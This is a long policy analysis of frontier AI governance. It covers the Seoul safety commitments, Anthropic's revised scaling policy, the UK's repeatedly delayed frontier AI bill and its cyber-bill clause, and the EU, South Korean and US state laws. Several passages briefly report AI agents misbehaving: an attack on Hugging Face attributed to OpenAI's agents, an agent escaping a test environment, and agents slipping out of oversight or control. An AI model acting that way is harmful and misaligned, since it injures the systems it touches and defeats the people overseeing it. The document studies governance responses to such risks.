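It is also hard to know whether companies follow their frameworks. An independent reviewer with access to a company's records could check, and Anthropic and G42 have committed to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The Seoul text requires a company only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

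### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's rewrite

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how difficult it is to prove a breach. Google released an experimental version of the model to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

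The parliamentarians had a fair complaint, because people were already using the model while the public knew little about its risks. But the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deployment and asks for "public transparency" without setting a deadline for publishing the assessment. The 2023 White House pledge, which Google had also signed, called for reports on significant new models and was a better basis for the complaint. No official had the job of settling the dispute under either commitment.

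The dispute over Anthropic concerns a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version was the first safety framework, and its central idea was that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions since then.

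Critics can point out that the Seoul pledge makes no exception for competition, and can argue that a company that would keep developing a dangerous model because a rival is close behind has abandoned the most important part of it. Defenders can answer that if one careful company stopped alone, it would leave development to less careful ones, and that Anthropic made the change openly.

The Seoul text describes all eight promises, including the promise to stop, as approaches that may evolve if a company explains why. Anthropic can therefore answer its critics by arguing that it followed the procedure. If that reading is right, any signatory can drop the promise to stop, the agreement's most important safeguard, by publishing its reasons.

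According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have now endorsed a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The Seoul commitments already include American and Chinese companies but give them no way to verify what the others are doing. Inspection is the main thing a treaty could add, but it would require the consent of the governments that the pledge was designed to work without.

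### How far pledges reach

Two of the nine leading companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments. Among the non-American companies, signing made no visible difference to the grades the institute's reviewers gave for safety frameworks. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba both got a D-, and Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek both got an F. The sample is tiny, but if signing had changed behaviour, the signatory in each pair should have scored higher.

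The signatories that missed the deadline have faced criticism but no penalty. Wang and colleagues observe that a company can claim to take part in a voluntary scheme without keeping its promises, and that the public may wrongly believe the company has changed. They also see an advantage in letting companies follow one approach across countries with very different legal systems. The Seoul text provides this, at least on paper, for 20 companies that no single law covers across their six home countries.

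The need to reach foreign companies cannot explain why the United States relies on pledges, because Congress could bind 11 of the 20 signatories directly. This explanation fits the UK, Australia or Kenya much better.

A country can also apply its law to any company that sells there, wherever the company is based. The EU does this with its duties for the most advanced models, which cover providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, Stelling and colleagues note, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as EU and US legal deadlines approached, so laws now explain some of the progress that might otherwise be credited to the Seoul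 pledge.

The usual reply is that most countries are much smaller than the EU, which has about 450 million people. If complying with a law would cost a developer $50 million a year in staff and delays, a developer that earns $3 billion a year in the EU will comply there. If it earns $30 million a year in a small country with the same law, it will do better by leaving, and the country will lose the product. Fining a company that has no office or assets in the country doesn't help, because courts elsewhere generally won't collect the fine.

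A regulator can block an AI service without cutting off access to the underlying model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot after the company said that European law did not apply to it. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights, which DeepSeek had published.

This reply is strong when a small country writes its own demanding rules, but much weaker when the country copies another government's. If ten small countries adopt identical rules, the developer pays the $50 million once and keeps $300 million in earnings, so it has reason to stay in all ten. A country could also require only the framework and incident reports that a developer already produces for California or the EU, which would cost the company almost nothing. The country's regulator would have a legal right to documents that, under the Seoul commitments, eight companies never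 published.

Such a law would still not let a small country test models before their release. A government without frontier developers depends on the companies' goodwill and on their home governments for that, whether it has a law or only a pledge, as the UK found in September 2026.

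## The UK's delayed frontier AI bill

The UK is the hardest case for most explanations of why governments rely on voluntary commitments. Labour won a 174-seat majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for frontier developers, and it inherited AISI, the best-funded public body for testing AI models. More than two years later, the UK still has no frontier AI law, and AISI can test unreleased models only with developers' permission.

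A majority that large removes most of the obstacles that stop bills in Washington. The governing party controls the timetable of the House of Commons, so no committee chair can block a government bill. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, can amend bills and delay most of them by about a year, but can't block them permanently. By convention, it doesn't try to defeat bills that carry out the governing party's manifesto promises. Although opponents could have delayed or complicated an AI bill, the decision not to introduce one was up to ministers alone.

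### From a manifesto promise to a postponed bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying official list of about 40 bills included no AI bill. It did include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which became important two years later.

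Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave more detail at a Financial Times conference that November. He said the government would legislate the following year, turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, and give AISI more independence from ministers. Officials in several countries have described the pledges as a first step towards a law, and Kyle's plan would have made them one.

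The Guardian later described the plan as a short bill that would have required companies to hand over their largest models to AISI for testing. The bill needed little technical detail because AISI was already running the tests.

On February 24, 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill to align the UK with the Trump administration. They had hoped to publish it before Christmas, but three Labour sources no longer expected it before the summer. One of them said that Trump's election had left the bill's future uncertain and that ministers didn't want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Publicly, the technology department said only that it was refining its proposals and would consult on them.

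The timing supports the sources' account, because Vance had warned foreign governments in Paris only two weeks earlier. But one source said a version of the bill had existed for months, while another said there were still no firm proposals. If the second was right, the bill was already late for ordinary reasons, and Trump's return made it easier to delay further. Unnamed insiders may also prefer blaming Washington to blaming their own colleagues.

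### Copyright enters the bill

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright. The bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, a delay of at least a year. A government source said it could be used to settle the copyright dispute.

That dispute was about whether AI companies could train their models on books, music and pictures without permission. The government had proposed letting them do so unless the owner of the work opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected, and the Lords held up a separate data bill for months to try to protect them. The data bill became law on June 19, 2025, but it left the question unsettled and only required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

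Adding copyright made the AI bill much harder to write. The short version concerned a few developers, most of them American, and several already gave AISI access voluntarily. The longer version affected everyone who makes a living from creative work and every company that trains a model. A member of Parliament who supported compulsory testing might have opposed the bill over its copyright clauses. Ministers may have hoped that supporters of each half would help pass the other, but no bill appeared.

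Liz Kendall replaced Kyle at the technology department in September 2025. By January 2026, peers were complaining about the delay. In a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said that the government had "stalled" after promising binding rules, and that companies had to prepare for heavy-handed measures without knowing whether any would come. The race argument leaves out this reason to legislate. A company deciding where to invest may prefer a modest law it can read to one that might arrive at any time.

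The parliamentary session that began in July 2024 lasted until spring 2026, nearly twice the usual length, and ended without an AI bill. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not announce one either, and King's Speeches do not include reasons for omissions.

### Narayan's case against a bill

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. He later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He gave the post to Kanishka Narayan, the third Labour Cabinet minister to lead on AI in about two years. The technology department that had worked on the bill no longer exists.

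At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his two reasons, which implied that the UK had in effect banned superintelligence without passing a law about it. Narayan said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

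Lawyers disputed the copyright claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training is lawful if a developer uses its own material or has a licence. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Buyers thought Narayan had a practical point, though, because licensing the enormous datasets involved would be difficult and expensive.

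Even if Narayan had been right about the law, copyright would be a poor substitute for safety rules. A model trained entirely on licensed text could still help someone attack a hospital's computers. UK copyright law also does little to restrict training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because there was no evidence that any had taken place in the UK. British users can still buy models that American companies trained in the US.

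Narayan made the same point a few days later, saying in a speech covered in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that much of the technology shaping the economy and national security "is being developed outside this country". That is a strong reason to regulate how companies supply frontier models in Britain, though it may also be a reason not to regulate how people build them there. He also promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks.

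On October 12, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. He announced that the government would use more AI in its cyber defence, and he announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also "considering" how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

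### The clause in the cyber bill

A week later, the government proposed an actual power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which originally had nothing to do with frontier developers. Since 2018, operators of essential services such as energy, health and water have had legal duties to protect their computer systems. The bill updates those duties, extends them to data centres and IT contractors, and requires companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Kendall introduced it on November 12, 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government reintroduced it in the new session on May 14, 2026, and it reached the Lords in June.

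Peers then tried to expand the bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from Lionel Tarassenko to give AISI statutory powers, which he based partly on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. John Birt proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and left out much of the economy, but ministers rejected the idea. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers had also asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

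On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow consultation with industry.

Accounts of the clause's scope differ widely. In a critical comment article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after the Commons debated the bill in late November, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.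 Miller is the technology chief of a company that sells AI security and wanted the clause to go further.

Suppose a British electricity company uses an agent built on an American model, and the agent cuts off customers by mistake. On both accounts, ministers could ask for information about what happened. On Smith's account, the American developer could also count as a critical supplier of the electricity company, which would let the government inspect the developer and order tests before anything else went wrong. This power would apply because the developer supplies a British company, so Britain would not have to claim authority over every developer in the world.

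Miller's account fits the government's stated purpose better. Smith may have described the most that ministers could do with the power, and Miller what they intend to do with it. British laws often give ministers broader powers than they plan to use, because ministers can write the details later, and this makes such powers hard to judge in advance. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

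Smith also objected that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left one day, October 26, as the only real opportunity to examine it. The clause gives the state its first powers over frontier developers and deserved more time, which it would have had if ministers had published the bill they promised in 2024.

Her other objection is that regulation slows British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK figure can't show the effect of a frontier AI law, since the country has none. If the AI Act explained the whole gap between the EU and the UK, it would account for four releases in every hundred. Data protection, competition and other rules probably explain some of them.

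By late November the Lords had added the clause and the Commons had debated it. In early December IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming". The bill will not end Britain's reliance on pledges for testing models before release, even once it is law. On the narrower account, ministers can ask questions after an agent has caused an incident, and Miller says companies will report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

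### What two parliamentary committees asked for

Parliament's own committees have pressed for much more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both chambers, found gaps in the law covering AI systems both before and after companies deploy them, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 14, 2026). It recommended a dedicated AI Act and a statutory body with power to test systems before they reach the market and to withdraw risky ones, as Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights*. The three lawyers doubted that one body could know enough about every industry, since a hospital and a law firm use AI in very different ways.

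The government replied on November 20, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Relying on these regulators makes sense for many of the committee's concerns. A medical regulator is better placed than a new AI office to judge software that reads X-rays, and an employer that discriminates with an algorithm is already breaking equality law. The approach works poorly for frontier models, because no specialist regulator is responsible for an agent that escapes from a test environment in California until it has harmed someone in a regulated sector, such as medicine, banking or employment.

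Two days before that reply, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had addressed frontier models directly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven MPs belonged to the governing Labour Party. They argued that Britain will gain from AI only if people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the evidence, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

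The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The table compares them with the testing bill that the Guardian described and with the cyber bill's clause, using Miller's narrower account of that clause.

| Gap | Testing bill planned in 2024 | Cyber bill clause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | No | No |
| No legal power to access models | Yes | Information only, after an incident |
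| No independent check of developers' safety claims | Partly, through AISI's tests | No |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | No | No |
| No mandatory safety assessment before release | Partly, through AISI's tests | No |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | No | Partly; not near misses |
| No power to stop unsafe development or release | No | No |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No | No |
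| Unclear liability and redress | No | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No | No |

The 2024 bill would have fully closed only one gap, though an important one. A legal right to test models would have given AISI a stronger position when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, even if it could not have guaranteed access.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. The separation makes sense because developers might tell AISI less if it could fine them or halt their work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk was acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI.

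The committee asked ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's G20 presidency. It also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, which would be by January 18, 2027.

### Burnham puts an international agreement first

Burnham gave a partial answer sooner. On November 30 he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' other committees. Over the weekend, AISI had written to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. Though "highly uncertain", it believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister set out four principles:

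- Humans keep control of AI systems at every level, and can tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, check whether developers are managing the risks.
- Developers build AI for good purposes and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, noticed that much of this echoed his committee's report. But the report asked for legal duties. The prime minister "has asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these principles at their summit in November 2027.

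Business Quarter reports that, when asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. He said the cyber bill offered a way to add further requirements, though it didn't fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. He also acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

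### Why the reasons kept changing

Ministers have postponed or declined to introduce the bill several times, for a different reason each time. Ministers stated some of these reasons publicly, while others come only from unnamed people quoted in the press.

| Date | Decision | Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Short testing bill slips to summer or later | Proposals need refining and consultation | Technology department |
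| February 2025 | Same delay | Alignment with Trump; fear of putting off AI companies | Unnamed Labour sources, in the Guardian |
| June 2025 | Wider bill planned for the next session | Settle copyright in the same law | Unnamed government source, in the Guardian |
| Autumn 2026 | No bill "for the sake of doing a bill" | Britain can't build superintelligence, and copyright law forbids it | Narayan |
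| November 2026 | No dedicated AI Act | Existing regulators can cover AI | Government reply to a committee |
| November 2026 | No bill before an international agreement | Common principles should come first | Burnham |

If a single obstacle had held up the bill, ministers would probably have kept naming it or legislated once it was gone. Their explanations may have changed for innocent reasons, since three Cabinet ministers have held the brief and AI has moved quickly. But that makes it hard to explain why ministers treated copyright as a reason to write a bigger bill in 2025 and as a reason not to write one in 2026.

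Lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain the delay. Sunak founded AISI to supply that knowledge, and by October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, yet the government was further from a frontier AI bill than when Kyle promised one. In its November letter, AISI still expressed great uncertainty about where AI was heading. Burnham treated that uncertainty as a reason to act urgently, whereas Sunak had treated it as a reason to wait. Britain has no body ready to act as a regulator, since AISI is not one, but the short bill of 2024 didn't need a regulator to get started.

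Blocked votes don't explain the delay either. The shortage of parliamentary time deserves more attention, since governments always have more bills than days to debate them and ministers have to compete for slots. But ministers still chose which bills to put forward. The 2024–26 session was unusually long, and the government used part of it to pass the data bill and introduce the cyber bill.

The events of October 2026 are even stronger evidence. On October 12 Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill, and on October 19 it tabled the AI clause. Lawyers had presumably been drafting the clause beforehand, and a clause is much simpler than a new Act with its own regulator. Even so, ministers found a way to legislate quickly when incidents involving AI agents had frightened enough people. They could have used the same route to create a narrow duty to submit models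 for testing, and Tarassenko's amendments on AISI's powers offered them something close to that.

The government's wish to stay close to Washington is the best-supported explanation for the delay in 2025. Several sources reported it independently of the reasons ministers gave, and Britain had a lot to lose. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two countries signed a technology agreement and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. The general race argument fits less well, because few frontier developers work in Britain and a law would have bound mostly American ones. According to the Guardian, ministers feared that those companies would invest elsewhere. The same concern for growth shaped the government's wider AI strategy, which witnesses to the human rights inquiry criticised for putting innovation ahead of effective regulation, according to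 a transcript published by UK Parliament.

This explanation was weaker by autumn 2026. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules in the United States, which made it harder to argue that compulsory testing would drive the company out of Britain. Burnham said that some people at the leading companies had told him that "intervention is needed". The government also tabled its AI clause only a week after confirming that AISI had regained access to American models. If the clause's powers are as broad as Smith believes, a government afraid of losing that access again would probably not have sought them over the same companies at that moment.

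No minister has said that a British law might lead Washington to cut off AISI again, but the September dispute must have made the risk obvious. That risk could explain why the clause covers incidents in British infrastructure, which the United States can hardly object to, rather than access to unreleased models, which it had just shown it could interrupt.

Burnham's preference for an international agreement fits the argument that UK law has limited reach abroad. Almost all the developers he worries about are foreign, and they would find common rules harder to avoid. But only some of his four principles need other countries' help. Without waiting for the G20, Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to report incidents and publish its safety assessments.

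His plan also looks like a summit deliverable, with a name, a host city, a date and Britain in the chair. His concern may still be sincere. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had just forced the government to take some of its services offline, and he said the attack had used AI tools. Reports of AI-assisted attacks had also risen sharply in November. Those events would have justified a bill as much as a compact.

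The simplest explanation is that no prime minister made frontier AI a high enough priority for long enough. Voters had not elected Labour to regulate AI, responsibility for it kept changing hands, and AISI's voluntary access made the lack of a law tolerable until September 2026. This explanation is difficult to prove because low priority could account for almost any bill that fails to appear. But if it was the main cause, a bill should become much more likely now that Burnham chairs a Cabinet committee on AI and calls the moment a "tipping point".

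The government has limited time to pass a frontier AI bill before the next general election, due by August 2029. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit in November 2027, they can't introduce a bill much before 2028. The original testing bill was meant to take a few months.

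## Governments that did pass frontier AI laws

By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and three American states had passed binding rules on the severe risks of frontier models. The three state laws share most of their text because New York and Illinois copied much of California's.

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone supplying such a model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the largest models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
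| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the most advanced models above 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, report to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 22, 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
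| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

### The European Union

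The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

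The threshold is only a default. The regulator can also consider a model's test results or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes experts who admired the Act's flexibility in its analysis of SB 53.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that fills in the Act's details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Its safety chapter asks providers to define levels of risk, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Providers must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral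 signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Unlike a company that declines a voluntary pledge, Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems did not change these dates. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

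The EU agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when it had very few people who could test a frontier model. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators worked out these rules during 2023. The Commission set up the AI Office only after they had reached a deal. Because their knowledge was limited, the negotiators wrote broad duties and left the technical content to a code of practice, which experts can revise without a new law.

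The EU also had many veto players. No party has a majority in the European Parliament, and the Council of national governments needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the population. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the compromise applied the strictest ones only to the largest models. All 27 governments endorsed the resulting AI Act in February 2024, and Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46.

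### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on December 26, 2024, 12 days after it impeached the president. The opposition held a majority, but the bill had support from both major parties.

The Act supports data centres, training and research, and it also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Its safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that also meet criteria for how advanced they are and how widely they could cause harm. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can hold responsible.

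The fines in South Korea's law are too small to deter a frontier developer. The law fines companies for ignoring an order to correct a safety failure, not for the failure itself. The country opened an AI safety institute a month before the vote, too late for its tests to have shaped the bill. The government answered concerns about falling behind in the AI race by including industrial support in the law and delaying the fines.

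### California's veto and its second attempt

California is the closest comparison with Washington. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two frontier AI bills there. The first, SB 1047, passed the state Assembly by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

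| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, security measures and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| Release | Prohibited if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed if the developer publishes a report |
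| Independent audit | Required | Not required |
| Public body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing emergency services office receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

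In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using size to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

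SB 53 doesn't resolve the objection about size, because it still selects developers by the computing power they use. Its revenue threshold makes it even less likely to cover small, specialised developers. It did drop the demanding duties that SB 1047 imposed based on size. In its analysis, the committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch" because the bill sets no standards for the safety work that developers must disclose.

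Newsom had also made the race argument a few weeks before the veto, when he told an industry conference that SB 1047 could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Tech Policy Press reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and other federal politicians from California shared the industry's concerns.

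After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier AI regulation. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It gave him the scientific basis he had asked for, but it doesn't fully explain the final bill, because legislators later weakened the bill in ways that addressed its opponents' objections. They dropped audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature each year.

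In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) cited the experts' report and the lack of national AI standards as his two main reasons for signing the bill. In 2024 he had pointed to work at the US AI Safety Institute as a sign that federal guidance was coming, though he accepted that California might have to act alone. By 2025 Trump had rescinded Biden's order, which strengthened the case for acting alone.

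Newsom's view of the industry had not changed. In his 2024 message, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and gave this as a reason to be careful with regulation. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeated the figure as proof that the state could regulate and still lead.

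Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its co-founder Jack Clark praised the bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", according to The Hill. Several trade groups still opposed it or wanted changes. The state Senate first passed it 37 to 0 and approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in both years, so party control can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The best explanation is that SB 53 imposed weaker duties, though the federal retreat also helped it pass.

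### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat like the legislature's leaders, signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

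New York kept a rulemaking power that California had given up. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The state will therefore build much of the capacity to run the law after passing it. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the agreed version, but a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman campaigned against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

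Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must see unredacted documents, check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and assess its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Developers also pay to administer the law.

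The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to AnIntent (2026), which credits NBC News. Particle News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and trade groups criticised it. Neither outlet is a strong source, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists the bill as broadly bipartisan. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship, but a bill with that much support would also have passed a divided legislature.

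Governor JB Pritzker blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered the race argument by comparing AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He told the Daily Herald that the government had built safeguards for each of them so that people could trust the technology. Safety rules did help aviation win passengers, but no country feared that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by building airliners faster.

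California returned to audits in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. The state will also recognise independent verification organisations, which volunteer to meet a higher standard. OpenAI supported both laws, and a software trade association opposed them as a California-only regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires developers to get an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. An audit may reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days later Newsom ordered officials to move some deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility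 of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

### What let these laws pass

The table sets the five laws against the five explanations for relying on pledges, and adds the position of the developers.

| | EU | South Korea | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity | AI Office came after the deal | New safety institute | No testing body; academics advised | No testing body; the law created an office | No testing body; emergency agency runs the law |
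| Veto players | Many, with no majority party | Opposition majority, near-unanimous vote | One party in control, yet one veto | One party in control, but the governor demanded changes | One party in control, near-unanimous vote |
| Race argument | Heavier duties only for the largest models | Industrial support and small fines | Audits and heavy penalties dropped | Penalties cut by 90% | Little visible effect |
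| Credit claiming | Promoted as the first comprehensive AI law | Promoted as an early national law | "First-in-the-nation" | Followed California | First to require audits |
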